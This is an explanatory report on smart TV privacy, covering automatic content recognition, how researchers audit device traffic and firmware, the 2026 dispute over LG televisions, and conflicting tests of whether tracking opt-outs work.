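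It is less clear whether informed buyers would refuse. In the 2016 television survey, 73% said they would be less likely to buy from a maker that had shared their data, but people often predict their own behaviour badly. Apthorpe and colleagues found that offering a price discount significantly changed how acceptable a data flow seemed in fewer than 10% of comparisons. This is some evidence that people do not regard privacy as something to sell. However, the study could have missed moderate effects, because it used a very strict test of significance and each comparison involved only a few dozen people. It also did not specify the size of the discount. A maker could test this better by selling the same television at two prices, one with data collection and one without.

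Even a fully informed buyer can agree to data collection only for themselves. Other members of the household at least benefit from the television's lower price, but a guest does not, and may not know that the device is listening.

Buyers also cannot know what will happen to the data later. Someone who accepted Vizio's terms a few years ago could not have predicted that Walmart would buy the company. A $42 saving is certain and immediate, but any harm depends on who later owns the data, how they use it and whether it leaks. People often accept risks, for example when they buy a car, but they usually have some idea of what could go wrong.

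The argument that a lower price justifies data collection is strongest for an adult who lives alone, understands what the television collects and would rather see advertising than pay more. That person has a good reason to accept the data flow. The argument cannot justify recording guests, and it is weak when owners misunderstand the terms.

### Harms beyond a loss of control

Fear and distress are the most widely reported harms. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) analysed 369 privacy incidents reported by members of the public. Most of the harms involved fear and a loss of psychological safety, with no tangible loss. The incidents concerned digital privacy in general, so they do not show how often household devices are responsible. In the smart speaker survey, 28.3% of owners had experienced privacy concerns, often because of accidental activations. This is good evidence that the devices worry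 some people, but a concern can be anything from passing unease to real anxiety.

Some people also change their behaviour to protect their privacy. Malkin and colleagues found that 7.8% of owners had turned off the microphone or unplugged the speaker for this reason, in some cases before a sensitive conversation. This is a small inconvenience for each of them, and it depends more on what they believe about the device than on what it sends.

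Exposure to the wrong people is rarer but more serious. The same researchers cite news reports of a smart speaker that recorded a conversation and sent it to one of the owner's contacts. This case and the leaked images from iRobot's test vacuum cleaners show that data from household devices can reach people who were never supposed to have it. Both cases are well documented, and almost anyone would recognise the harm, but they are isolated and don't show how often this happens to ordinary owners.

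Friends, relatives and partners can misuse devices too. *Characterizing Everyday Misuse of Smart Home Devices* (Moh, Datta and colleagues) began with a survey of 100 people about cases in which someone used a device without permission and caused harm. Such misuse can happen even if the maker shares nothing with advertisers. A stored history of recordings can make it easier, because one member of a household may be able to play back what another has said.

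There is much less evidence of financial loss or discrimination. Nobody appears to have traced a higher price, a refused loan or a lost job to data from a television, speaker or appliance. Such a loss would be very hard to detect, because the person affected would see the decision but not the data behind it. Citron and Solove describe a data broker that sold a woman's work address to a man who then killed her, which shows that even ordinary personal information can be dangerous, but the address did not come from a household device.

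## What an outsider can learn from a device's network traffic

A device gives its owner few signs of what it sends. In Consumer Reports' *Testing Smart TVs for privacy and security*, testing lead Cody Feng says that privacy and security problems usually don't show on the surface of a product. Some companies put their label on another manufacturer's device without checking whether it shares data, so they may not know about these problems either. To check independently, an outsider can record the device's traffic and, with more skill, try to decrypt it or examine the software.

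### How a black-box audit works

In a black-box audit, the tester has to copy the device's traffic. The tester can make a computer act as the device's router, as in the 2024 audit of Samsung and LG televisions. Côté instead used a network switch that copies everything passing through one socket to another, where a computer running the free program Wireshark records it. A switch next to the television also captures what the set sends to phones and printers in the home. A recording made on the internet side of the router would miss that local traffic and mix the television's data with data from the home's other devices.

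The device must then be in a known state. Côté and his colleagues reset each device to its factory settings and noted every prompt during setup, so they knew which terms they had accepted. It also helps to leave the device idle for a few hours first, because a television on its home screen still checks for updates, fetches advertisements and sends telemetry.

Next, the tester plays known content and changes one condition at a time. If someone watches Netflix with ACR on and then plays a console game with ACR off, a change in traffic could come from the setting or the game. Playing the same film over HDMI both times rules out the content as the cause.

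Repeating the test helps rule out coincidence. Suppose a tester records network traffic for eight hours while the same material plays, with ACR on for four hours and off for four, in random order. If the setting had no effect, the chance that the four hours with the most traffic would be exactly those with ACR on is 1 in 70. One hour of each would be much weaker evidence, because the hour with more traffic would have ACR on half the time by chance.

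The tester sorts the traffic by endpoint and looks for servers whose traffic differs after the change. Server names can help identify what the traffic is for, but they can also mislead. With automatic content recognition (ACR) on, a Sony Bravia in Côté's tests contacted three addresses ending in "samba.tv", which belong to the supplier of its ACR feature. It also contacted "app-measurement.com", a Google analytics address that many unrelated apps use, so traffic to that address alone is poor evidence of ACR.

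The volume and timing of traffic can also suggest what a device is sending or receiving. If a TV starts sending small bursts of data at regular intervals when a film begins, and stops when someone turns off automatic content recognition (ACR), the bursts probably carry recognition data. A single large download at 3 a.m. is more likely to be a software update.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption cannot hide where a message is going, because the network has to deliver it. Before contacting a server, a device usually looks up the server's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. Many devices send these lookups unencrypted, and the name is often readable again at the start of the encrypted connection.

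Sometimes the domain name a device contacts reveals what the traffic contains. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that watching LG Channels, LG's free streaming service, produced network requests that could reveal the channel. Anyone able to see those requests, such as the internet provider, would not need to decrypt anything to identify it.

The amount of data a device sends can also rule out some kinds of upload. At 16 kilobits a second, a low but intelligible quality, an hour of speech takes up 7.2 megabytes. If a speaker sends 200 kilobytes in an hour, it cannot be uploading continuous sound at that quality. But it could be sending a transcript, since an hour of speech at 150 words a minute and six bytes a word takes up only 54 kilobytes. The device could also store sound and send it the next day, so a short test is weak evidence that it kept nothing.

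A traffic recording doesn't show how the data are later used or stored, and it may not show which data belong to which feature. Côté found no clear difference in server names or traffic volume on a TCL QM8K television between ACR on and off. He suggests that any ACR data were mixed with the television's other traffic, and he does not conclude that the television ignored the setting.

He also used Netflix for the comparison he plots for the TCL. In the 2024 audit, the Samsung and LG sets probably sent no fingerprints while a Netflix app was open. If the TCL behaves the same way, turning ACR off during Netflix would make no difference even if the setting works. A comparison using a laptop or games console would be more informative.

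### Decrypting traffic with a substitute certificate

A tester can sometimes read encrypted traffic by placing a computer, called an intercepting proxy, between the device and the server. When a device opens a secure connection, the server sends a certificate, a digital document that ties the server's name to an encryption key. Before sending anything private, the device checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate.

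The proxy responds in the server's place with a certificate the tester made for the server's name. If the device accepts the certificate, it encrypts its data with a key the proxy has. The proxy decrypts the data and saves a readable copy for the tester, then re-encrypts the data and forwards it to the real server, so the device keeps working normally.

Most devices reject the substitute certificate because no authority they trust has signed it. On a laptop, the owner can add the tester's certificate to the list of trusted authorities, but televisions, speakers and refrigerators rarely have a menu for this. Some software accepts only a certificate or key that its developers have built in, a practice called pinning. It rejects the substitute even if the owner has added the tester's certificate to the list.

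The certificate check that stops a tester from reading a device's traffic also stops a criminal on the same Wi-Fi from reading it, so a rejection isn't evidence that the maker has something to hide. Security and transparency conflict here, but makers could reduce the conflict by giving owners a safe way to read their own device's data.

Interception can also affect the result. A device that cannot make a secure connection may stop working, or it may retry every few seconds and generate more traffic than usual. One app may accept the certificate while another on the same television rejects it, so the traffic that can be read may not be typical of the rest. Even after decryption, a fingerprint looks like arbitrary numbers to anyone who doesn't know how the software computed it.

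### What firmware analysis adds

Firmware is the software stored on a device. An analyst can obtain it from an update file or copy it from a memory chip, then use a decompiler to turn the machine code into code closer to what the programmers wrote. If the maker has encrypted the update, the analyst has to find the key first.

An analyst who reads the code can see which sensors a feature uses, how it computes a fingerprint, which server it contacts and what happens when someone changes a setting. For example, turning off "viewing information" might stop the program that samples the screen, or the program might keep running and add a marker to each upload showing that the owner has refused advertising. An analyst with only a recording of the traffic might not be able to distinguish this marker from a small change in an ordinary log.

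Code on a device may never run, because makers often install the same software on many models, leave old functions in place and turn features on from a server. Analysts therefore also examine the device while it is running. They may root it (gain full administrative control) and then inspect its programs, its logs and outgoing data before it is encrypted.

Rooting gives a much better view, but it also changes the device. Someone with full control can make a television do things its ordinary software never would. A microphone recording from a rooted set shows that the hardware can capture sound, but not that an untouched set does. To show that, the tester would have to find the maker's own software starting the recording.

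An analyst can't determine what software runs on the maker's servers from the code or logs on the device. An update may also replace the firmware soon after the analyst finishes.

### When traffic continues after an opt-out

Suppose a television exchanges 4,500 kilobytes an hour with one server during a broadcast, but only 250 on its home screen. After the owner turns ACR off, it exchanges 4,300 kilobytes an hour during the next broadcast and still 250 on the home screen. The opt-out seems to have failed, but the table lists three possible explanations.

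| Explanation | What the traffic does after the opt-out | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition continues | Rises when a broadcast starts | Fingerprints in the decrypted traffic, and company records of programmes it identified after the opt-out |
| The server discards the fingerprints | Rises when a broadcast starts | Fingerprints in the decrypted traffic, and server code and logs that show the deletion |
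| The endpoint also carries diagnostics | Follows faults, restarts and other events, whatever the picture shows | Fault reports in the decrypted traffic, or firmware that sends only such reports to this server |

In this example, ordinary crash reports are an unlikely explanation because the TV's traffic differs between the broadcast and the home screen. The TV might still be sending other diagnostics, such as reports on the quality of the aerial signal. To check, the tester could connect a laptop by HDMI and alternate between a film and a black screen without changing the connection. If the traffic falls whenever the screen goes black, the data probably depend on the picture. If the traffic stays the same, the tester learns less, because a fingerprint may have the same length for every picture.

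To test whether the server receives diagnostics, the tester could trigger events that belong in a fault log, for example by disconnecting the Wi-Fi or forcing an app to close. A burst of traffic after each event would show that the server receives such reports, but it might also receive fingerprints. Reading the contents of the traffic or examining the firmware would be more reliable.

A tester can't determine from traffic recorded in the home whether the server uses the fingerprints or discards them, so they can only look for effects. They could play an obscure film from a laptop, without searching for it on any other device, and see whether the television later recommends something similar. A close match would suggest that recognition continued, but the lack of one would prove little, because the company might use the data only to count audiences.

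In 2013, a British owner of an LG television, writing as DoctorBeet, was able to read his set's traffic. According to the electronics enthusiast site Hackaday (2013), the set sent the channel's name and a unique identifier every time he changed the channel, even after he switched "Collection of watching info" off.

LG replied that details such as the channel and broadcast source were "not personal but viewing information", which it used for recommendations. IB Times' *LG Admits To Smart TV Spying* also quotes LG as saying that one feature was not fully implemented and that "no personal data was ever collected or retained". LG promised a software update. An owner who can read the traffic can check whether a television sends certain information, but not whether a server retains it. Nor can he determine from the recording whether a viewing history linked to a unique identifier is personal. Encryption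 has since made televisions safer from eavesdroppers, but it has also made it much harder for owners to discover what their televisions send.

### What owners can do themselves

The easiest tool to use is probably IoT Inspector, a free program that academic researchers developed for people without specialist equipment. It runs on a computer on the home network and redirects a chosen device's traffic through that computer by falsely identifying it as the router. The program shows which servers the device contacts, when, and how much data they exchange. Volunteers used it to collect the household data in the earlier study of local network traffic. It does not decrypt the traffic, and it can slow the network or disrupt some devices.

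Router logs require no extra software, but many home routers show only a traffic total for each device, which is nearly useless for finding ACR on a television that streams. High-definition video can take 3 gigabytes an hour, while the US LG set in the 2024 audit exchanged about 4.6 megabytes an hour with its ACR server during broadcast television, or about 0.15% as much. A log of DNS lookups is more useful because it lists the servers by name.

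An owner can get such a log from a DNS filter such as Pi-hole, a free program that runs on a small computer. The filter can also block a server by not giving the device its address. If the owner blocks one server and voice search stops working, the feature probably depends on that server. But a device may avoid the filter by using a different DNS service or an address built into its software. Côté warns that blocking can also break unrelated features when a maker uses the same server for viewing data and other purposes. A count of blocked lookups can be misleading because a device that gets no answer may repeat its request hundreds of times.

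With these tools, an owner can learn that a vacuum cleaner contacts a server every night, but not whether it is sending a map or a fault report. It is easier to protect the household than to find out what a device sends. Malwarebytes' *LG TV flaws could let attackers listen in, even in standby mode* (2026) recommends putting televisions and other smart devices on a separate or guest network, which limits what they can reach but may stop a phone from casting to the screen. Every television Côté tested could work offline as a display for HDMI devices after initial setup. The Roku set had no simple setting for this, so he had to unplug the network cable or remove the television from the Wi-Fi.

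Fuller tests take much more skill, time and money than comparing traffic, which a patient hobbyist could learn to do in a few weekends with a cheap switch. Unpacking and decompiling firmware is skilled work, and rooting can ruin a television. ChannelNews' *LG Smart TVs Are Hard Core Spying Devices Both On & Off* reports that Gamers Nexus and its partners spent more than 500 hours and about $70,000 investigating LG televisions. Five hundred hours is about three months of full-time work for one person, and the investigation covered a few models from one brand.

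Testers also face legal risks. US copyright law generally prohibits people from bypassing the technical locks on software, even on a device they own. A temporary exemption covers good-faith research into security flaws, but it may not cover a tester who only wants to know which viewing data a television sends, because unwanted data collection is not necessarily a security flaw. Licence agreements often forbid reverse engineering too. Someone who records all the traffic in a home may also intercept the communications of guests or housemates, which can be an offence without their consent.

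### The dispute over LG televisions

On September 6, 2026, Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel that tests computer hardware, published a 135-minute video called "216,000,000 Spy TVs". The number refers to LG's televisions worldwide, not to sets that anyone examined. The channel worked with Level1Techs, another technology channel, and independent security researchers including MrBruh and uturn. They recorded traffic, decrypted and decompiled firmware, rooted test sets and inspected their logs. As far as the published accounts show, they used every method described above except a substitute certificate.

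The clearest finding is that the televisions searched the home network for other devices. In Ars Technica's *LG TV shown scanning LAN for third-party phones and other devices* (2026), Steve Burke, editor-in-chief of Gamers Nexus, says that an LG G5 "crawled our entire network" and found dozens of unrelated devices, including his colleagues' phones and smartwatches. CyberInsider lists printers, servers and heating equipment among the devices found, and says that the information about them included device names, MAC addresses and internal IP addresses. The firmware could also detect the names and signal strengths of nearby Wi-Fi networks.

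A television can do a scan like this without breaking into any device. A typical home network has room for 254 devices, and the television can send a short request to each possible address and note which ones reply. Some of these requests normally go to every device on the network, so an owner could check for them by running Wireshark on a laptop. The finding agrees with the earlier study of local network traffic, in which an LG television sent search requests.

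LG confirmed the scanning. In its first statement, which TechRadar's *'It's extremely creepy': LG TVs collect far more data on you* prints in full, the company called it a standard function of smart TVs that lets them find and connect to nearby devices. This reasonably explains why a television looks for a phone that someone wants to cast from, but not what LG does with the list of devices that nobody has connected to the television.

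Reports differ on whether the list leaves the home. The Next Web's *LG denies the standby recording. It confirms the network scanning* cites a report in The Verge that the data went back to LG Ad Solutions, LG's advertising business. Novaknown's *Your LG TV May Be Taking Inventory of Your Home Network* (2026), which relies on a longer Ars Technica report, says it is unclear whether LG receives the information or uses it for advertising. A list of 30 devices at 100 bytes each would be only 3 kilobytes, so it would be easy to miss in encrypted traffic. Someone with root access to the TV could look for the list in the data the TV prepares for upload.

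LG Ad Solutions has added to the suspicion by advertising that it can reach 363 million "addressable secondary devices" in the US. Sharma, in *LG smart TVs caught logging audio with screen off*, attributes this reach to tracking other hardware on the same network, but Novaknown points out that nobody has shown it is connected to the scans. A company can also link a phone to a television through their shared IP address, without scanning anything. The 363 million figure is exactly eleven times the 33 million US sets from which LG Ad Solutions said it had data in 2025, so it may have been calculated from an average per household rather than counted.

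CyberInsider reports that the investigation also found ACR active in some configurations when a television served mainly as an HDMI display, and that the researchers estimated one set could exchange about 4 gigabytes of ACR-related data a month. The US LG set in the 2024 audit would have exchanged only about 3.3 gigabytes in 30 days of continuous broadcast television. The newer sets may send more, or the investigators may have counted more servers.

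LG says that ACR is opt-in and that it analyses HDMI content only when someone has enabled personalised advertising or recommendations. The reports of continued recognition contradict this only if the investigators had turned both off. Information Age's *‘They’re lying’: LG denies ‘spy TV’ claims* (2026) quotes the company as saying that without consent, "ACR data is not used for advertising purposes". This promise is harder to test because it concerns how LG uses the data, and it would be true even if a television continued to send fingerprints and LG used them for something else.

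#### Audio from a compromised television

The most alarming reports said that LG televisions recorded sound while they appeared to be off. Sharma wrote that a set disconnected from the network kept saving voice input and uploaded the files when it reconnected. He did not mention that the researchers had taken control of the set, which considerably changes what the test shows.

CyberInsider explains that the researchers made these recordings after gaining control of test units. They captured sound from built-in microphones, remote-control microphones and USB webcams, as well as from a conference call playing through the television. A G5 kept recording after they took it offline, and they retrieved the audio once it reconnected. Malwarebytes likewise describes a demonstration of what a compromised television could do. CyberInsider concludes that the tests do not show that LG secretly records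 conversations.

The researchers also reported security flaws that could let an attacker run software on a television and take control of parts of it. They have withheld the details so that LG can fix the flaws first. This is a serious risk, but it differs from a maker collecting sound through its ordinary software, because an attacker has to exploit the flaws and a security update can remove them.

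Sharma reports that webOS, LG's television operating system, logged voice prompts as plain text. The log was on the television itself, so nobody could have discovered it by watching encrypted traffic. The Next Web reported that LG had not publicly answered a claim that voice commands were stored without encryption. A log of deliberate requests is not evidence that the television recorded other conversations.

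#### The denial and the answer

LG said the claims were "not true". It said a television processes voice data only when someone holds down the voice button on the remote, or says a wake word with Far-Field voice recognition turned on. According to the trade publication ERT, LG also said that a set in standby listens for the wake word only if the owner has enabled that feature. LG says the television handles this sound on the device, deletes it promptly and sends nothing to a server unless it detects the wake word.

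Gamers Nexus responded by accusing LG of lying. It said the video contained demonstrations and tests, and challenged LG to publish evidence against them. It also argued that LG could not guarantee its televisions did not eavesdrop while the reported security flaws remained unfixed, and complained that LG had not said whether or how it was fixing them.

LG and Gamers Nexus were partly arguing about different things. LG denied that its own software records conversations, while the demonstrations showed that someone who controls the television can make it record them. Gamers Nexus is right that a company cannot guarantee the behaviour of a device that an attacker can take over, but this does not make LG's description of its normal software a lie. LG offered no evidence beyond its own statement, although it has the source code and server records and could let an independent auditor examine them.

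The Next Web suggests testing whether the microphone is live when the screen is off. That alone would not be enough, because LG already says the microphone is live in standby for owners who use the wake word. A better test would use an unrooted retail set with Far-Field recognition turned off. The tester would put it in standby in a quiet room, play speech during random hours, and compare uploads from the hours with and without speech. They would then keep recording the network traffic for several days in case the set sent stored sound later.

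An extra 7 megabytes for each hour of speech would be strong evidence against LG. If the traffic did not change, the tester could conclude that this set, running this version of its software, did not continuously upload sound at ordinary quality during the test. Short clips or transcripts could still go unnoticed, so the tester would also need to check the firmware for any program that opens the microphone in standby.

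## Whether switching tracking off works

Makers often answer objections to tracking by saying that owners can turn it off. On a television, the switch for automatic content recognition (ACR) is usually a choice during setup or a setting in a menu. Researchers have tested these switches far more than the ones on speakers and appliances, and their results conflict. In 2024, Anselmi and colleagues found that ACR traffic from a Samsung and an LG television stopped after they turned tracking off. In 2026, one team found that similar traffic from a Samsung set continued after an opt-out, while another found that it stopped.

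### Four things a switch might do

Turning off ACR could have any of four effects:

- The television stops sampling the picture or sound.
- The television stops sending fingerprints.
- The company stops using viewing data for advertising.
- The company deletes the viewing data it already has.

Each of these can happen without the others. A television could keep sampling the picture to adjust its colours but send nothing. It could also keep sending fingerprints that the company no longer uses for advertising. Even if all collection stops today, the company may still have years of viewing history.

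A traffic test can directly confirm only that the television sent no data to the servers the tester had identified during the recording. It cannot confirm that sampling has stopped, though it could show that sampling continues if the tester knew that the data being sent were new fingerprints. Advertising and deletion happen on the company's servers, so an owner must rely on the company's promises about them.

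Companies make different promises about what happens to viewing data after a user switches tracking off. In 2026, the technology site The Verge sent 17 yes-or-no questions to 11 makers of televisions and streaming devices, and seven answered. *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026), a Taiwan-based community's summary of The Verge's reporting, compares the answers with the companies' policies. Samsung told The Verge that its televisions stop collecting new viewing data immediately after an opt-out, and that it deletes the automatic content recognition data it has already collected. Under its policy, Roku keeps the data it collected while the feature was on and may still share it with third parties.

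Suppose two people turn off ACR after two years, one on a Samsung TV and one on a Roku TV. If both companies do as they say, Samsung will have no ACR history for the first household, while Roku will still have two years of it for the second. Recording the traffic from either TV could not reveal this difference.

### The Northeastern University study

The largest test of ACR opt-outs is *Watching the Watchers*, by four researchers at Northeastern University. They tested 12 televisions from ten manufacturers. They wanted to compare operating systems, so their first priority in choosing sets was to cover every major one. The eight systems in the study run about 95% of smart TVs in the US.

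The researchers tested ten viewing scenarios on each television, including broadcasts, streaming apps and HDMI devices. They ran each scenario with ACR on and again after opting out through the television's settings. A control computer played the same material on every set through an aerial connection, an HDMI cable and screen mirroring, while other equipment recorded all the traffic.

The study includes 5,943 experiments across twelve televisions, ten scenarios and two settings, or about 25 for each of the 240 combinations. With this much repetition, a difference between "on" and "off" is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the sample is still only twelve televisions, so a quirk of one model could look like a feature of its whole operating system.

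The researchers identified ACR servers by how they responded to controlled content, not by their names, and then compared the traffic to those servers across scenarios and settings. This method could mistake another kind of server for an ACR server, such as one that supplies programme information when the channel changes or receives reports on picture quality.

The Verge described the results on November 4, 2026. With ACR on, every television that produced ACR traffic produced it during aerial broadcasts. On all but the Google and Amazon televisions, ACR also covered the maker's own streaming services. It covered HDMI devices too, but the televisions produced almost no ACR traffic during Netflix, YouTube and other companies' apps. The 2024 audit found much the same for apps and HDMI, so the evidence for that pattern now comes from more than two brands.

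After the opt-out, most of the televisions stopped sending data to the suspected ACR servers. The table shows the exceptions and what the companies say about them.

| Television | Traffic to suspected ACR servers after the opt-out | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Fell, but continued during broadcasts, Samsung's own streaming service and HDMI | Collection stops immediately |
| Roku and TCL sets with Roku's operating system | Continued on The Roku Channel | The setting does not cover content streamed over the internet |
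| Vizio | Did not change | The traffic is diagnostic and performance data |

Nearly all of this traffic was encrypted. The researchers say they could not confirm whether the traffic that remained after an opt-out was ACR data, or whether the companies processed or kept it. The study shows that three companies' televisions kept contacting servers that had earlier responded to the picture or sound, but it doesn't prove that any of the companies ignored the owner's choice.

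The remaining traffic suggests that Samsung televisions may still collect viewing data after tracking is switched off, because it appeared during broadcasts, Samsung's own streaming and HDMI use, when ACR normally operates. There is no obvious reason for ordinary fault reports to follow that pattern. However, the switch did reduce traffic, and the television might have stopped sending fingerprints while still reporting which input was in use. If the remaining data described what people watched, Samsung's statement that collection stops immediately would be false, but only Samsung or someone who decrypted the traffic could tell.

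After publication, Vizio denied that the encrypted traffic was ACR data and called it routine operational data. This would explain why opting out made no difference, since a television may send diagnostics whatever the owner has chosen. But if those servers received only diagnostics, the television must have sent its ACR data somewhere else while the feature was on, so the researchers missed the real ACR server and did not test Vizio's opt-out. If the servers received both kinds of data, opting out should normally have reduced the traffic, unless the ACR data were too small a part of it to notice. Vizio could settle the matter by naming its ACR servers and letting an auditor read the traffic from one test television.

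### Roku's exception for its own channel

The Northeastern researchers found that Roku's ACR still applied to The Roku Channel, the company's own streaming service, after an opt-out. They found this on sets from two brands, so a fault in one model is unlikely to explain it. The result needs less guesswork because, according to Roku's ACR policy, turning the feature off does not affect data collected when someone accesses or streams content over the internet. Roku calls the feature Smart TV Experience, and told The Verge that it is off by default in the US.

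Roku probably learns little from the exception that it could not learn anyway, since any streaming service knows which programmes it sends. ACR might also record which advertisements appeared on the screen and for how long, but a streaming app can usually do that too. The setting still protects what people watch through an aerial or an HDMI cable, which Roku could not identify as easily without ACR.

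The main problem is that an owner could reasonably take "off" to mean off everywhere. According to *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions*, the menus on the TCL set disclosed the exception, but those on Roku's own television did not. Personalised advertising also continues after an owner turns off Smart TV Experience, and refusing it requires finding a different setting.

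### The flaw in Vidaa televisions

The Northeastern researchers also found a way to read some ACR data without breaking any encryption. A flaw in Vidaa, an operating system for televisions from Hisense, Toshiba and other brands, let them receive ACR results from other people's sets. In three hours, they collected data from more than a million televisions.

Each message contained an audio fingerprint, the input in use and a permanent identifier. An outsider could have used the identifier to follow the same television for as long as the flaw lasted, and could have worked out what was playing by comparing the fingerprints with those of known programmes. Someone who learned which identifier belonged to a household could then have looked up its viewing, even without a name in the messages.

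Vidaa confirmed the flaw and added a login requirement, which should stop strangers from getting other households' data just by asking for it. But the messages were still unencrypted when The Verge published its report, so anyone able to intercept them, such as the internet provider, could presumably read them.

The flaw is much better evidence of what a television sends than the size and timing of encrypted traffic. It confirms that ACR on these sets produced a fingerprint and attached it to a lasting identifier, as researchers had inferred for other brands. It also gives owners a practical reason to turn ACR off, whatever they think about advertising, because a company cannot expose fingerprints it never receives. Vidaa was not among the systems whose ACR traffic continued after an opt-out.

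### The RTINGS tests

For the RTINGS report of July 2026, Côté and his colleagues tested ten televisions and five other devices. If a device offered a choice about ACR, they recorded its traffic with ACR allowed and again after turning ACR off or withdrawing permission. They repeated the tests with apps, HDMI devices, a USB drive and games consoles, and while the tested device was idle.

On three televisions, a Samsung S95F, a Sony Bravia 8 II and an LG G5, the testers could clearly separate ACR-related traffic from the rest. With ACR on, these sets sent small, regular bursts of data to servers with recognisable names. When the testers turned ACR off, the bursts "stopped or changed dramatically". On the Samsung, regular spikes of traffic to "log-ingestion.samsungacr.com" disappeared.

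Côté's conclusion that the opt-outs "were not fake" fairly summarizes the three clear cases, but those are fewer than half of the televisions he tested. On the other models, he could not isolate the ACR traffic well enough to tell whether the setting had worked. He also says the tests looked for services already known or easy to identify, and were not a complete audit of every server or privacy claim.

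RTINGS and Northeastern disagree less than their headlines suggest. Northeastern found remaining traffic on televisions running Samsung, Roku and Vizio systems. RTINGS had no clear result for its Roku or Vizio television, so they directly conflict only over Samsung.

### Why the tests disagree about Samsung

The content on the screen may explain much of the difference. RTINGS's published comparison for the Samsung set used Netflix, like the one for the TCL, but Northeastern found almost no ACR traffic during Netflix even with the feature on. It found the remaining Samsung traffic during broadcasts, Samsung's own streaming service and HDMI. A television could therefore pass the Netflix test and still send data during a broadcast. RTINGS tested other inputs but did not publish the same before-and-after comparison for them.

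The two teams may also have watched different servers. RTINGS looked for names it recognised, while Northeastern looked for servers that responded to the content. Suppose a television sends fingerprints to a server with "acr" in its name and a summary of each session to another with an ordinary name. If turning ACR off stops only the fingerprints, a tester watching only the first server will see the traffic stop and report success, while a tester watching both will see some traffic continue.

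"Off" may also have meant different settings. In the 2024 audit, the researchers changed six privacy settings on the Samsung television together, and the traffic stopped. Someone who turned off only Viewing Information Services, Samsung's main ACR setting, might leave on another feature that sends data to the same servers, such as personalised advertising.

The models and dates also differed, and Samsung may have changed its software between the tests. The 2024 audit also found that ACR behaved differently in the UK and the US when the sets played the makers' free streaming services. Roku's answer to The Verge about default settings covered only the US, and the other companies that answered did not say which countries theirs covered. An American test may therefore not apply to the same model in Taiwan or Germany.

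A fairly simple experiment could settle most of this. A tester would play an aerial broadcast on one Samsung model running one software version and record the traffic to every server on both teams' lists. They would then turn off Viewing Information Services, followed by the other privacy settings one at a time, and publish the kilobytes sent at each step. If the traffic stopped only after the last setting, both the 2024 result and the Northeastern result could be right.

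Even without that experiment, there is good evidence that turning ACR off usually reduces what a television sends. It stopped the traffic on most of the Northeastern sets and clearly changed it on all three televisions where RTINGS could see it. The evidence that it always stops everything is much weaker.

### Finding the switch

Owners can switch off automatic content recognition (ACR) only if they can find the setting, and its name rarely mentions recognition. Côté lists the following names for it.

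| Brand or system | Name of the setting or feature |
|---|---|
| Samsung | Viewing Information Services |
| LG | Viewing Information Agreement |
| Sony | Samba Interactive TV |
| TCL | Interactive Service |
| Vizio | Viewing Data |
| Hisense sets with Vidaa | Enhanced Viewing Service |

Users could easily fail to recognize "Interactive Service" as a tracking setting. Someone who has learned where to find the setting on a Samsung TV would not know what to look for on a TCL.

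On the Roku television, Côté first encountered a description of ACR in a privacy policy linked from a screen about the voice remote. To finish setting up the remote, he had to select "I understand". An owner could reasonably think this was about the microphone. On the Vizio set, once the testers had agreed to share data, they could withdraw consent only by resetting the whole television and refusing during setup.

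Amazon told The Verge that ACR is off by default, which does not fit what RTINGS found a few months earlier. On Amazon's Ember Artline television, Côté found that two settings he considers related to ACR, "Device Usage Data" and "Collect App and Over-The-Air Data", were on by default. Amazon may have changed the defaults between July and November, or it may not regard these settings as ACR. In either case, an owner who wants to keep broadcast viewing private would need both settings off.

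TCL told The Verge that users choose whether to turn on ACR at initial setup and can turn it off later. The TCL QM8K that RTINGS tested required people to accept a privacy policy that mentioned ACR, and offered no separate way to refuse ACR until setup was finished. TCL also attributed ACR to the operating system's provider or to other companies' software. Google, which provides the operating system on that set, said that its system does not itself use ACR to capture video from the screen but that television makers may install separate ACR software. An owner who asks which company is responsible for the switch could be sent from one to the other.

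Samsung and LG also say that ACR is off by default, although opting in was the default choice during setup in the 2024 audit.

Picture settings can also turn recognition on. The prompt for Vidaa's "Enhanced (ACR)" picture mode leaves unclear whether the company may also use the recognition data for advertising. Someone who refused ACR during setup might turn on this mode months later without realising that the two choices could be connected.

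### After an update

After a software update, a privacy switch that is still off may no longer cover everything the owner meant to refuse. The update can add a feature with its own privacy setting, or start sending an existing kind of data to a different server. A company can also remove a choice altogether, as Amazon did when it withdrew the option not to send voice recordings.

Owners can reduce this risk by checking the privacy menu after an update, and especially after a factory reset, which generally erases earlier choices. A photograph of the menu makes changes easier to spot. These precautions don't reveal changes on the company's servers, and few people will repeat the check every few months for the life of a television.

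Testers also need to repeat their work after major updates, and automation like Northeastern's makes this much more practical. A computer can run overnight the same material that would take a person with a remote control months, and flag any server whose traffic has changed.

### Disconnecting the device

An owner who doesn't trust the settings can disconnect the television from the internet. It then has no obvious way to send viewing data to its maker, whatever its settings or privacy policy. The owner can easily confirm that it is disconnected by checking the home router's list of connected devices. This protection is most reliable if the television stays offline, because it could store data and upload it after reconnecting.

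Some televisions are harder to keep offline because they require an account during setup. In the RTINGS tests, the testers needed both a Roku account and internet access to set up the Roku Pro Series, and a Hisense U8QG required a Google account. The Sony and a TCL set with the same Google operating system could instead be set up as a "basic TV". An owner who has to connect a set once can disconnect it afterwards, but the company will already have linked the television to an account.

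An owner loses much more by taking a television offline than by turning off ACR, which Techlicious says makes advertisements less targeted but doesn't remove them. An offline television loses its streaming apps, the manufacturer's free channels, online recommendations and any voice search that needs a server. It also stops receiving security updates over the internet, which matters less while nobody can reach the set through the network but becomes a risk if the owner reconnects it years later.

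Most people who disconnect a television from the internet will want a streaming box to replace its apps, and the box can collect much of the same information. If a household watches Netflix, YouTube and Disney+ through one device, the company behind the device may learn how the household divides its time among them. Côté found that the Roku Ultra had essentially the same setup and privacy terms as the Roku television, so switching between them changes little. Amazon's Fire TV Stick required an Amazon account, and the Nvidia Shield required accepting terms from both Nvidia and Google.

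The Apple TV 4K could be set up without a sign-in, but downloading apps required one. Apple told The Verge that the device does not use ACR, though Apple can still collect viewing information through its TV app.

A streaming box has one advantage even if its maker collects as much as the television's did, because it handles only what people watch through it. If a laptop and a games console are plugged directly into an offline television, the box does not receive their pictures and cannot fingerprint them. This solves most of the problem for someone whose main worry is that a television might analyse a work document or a family photograph.

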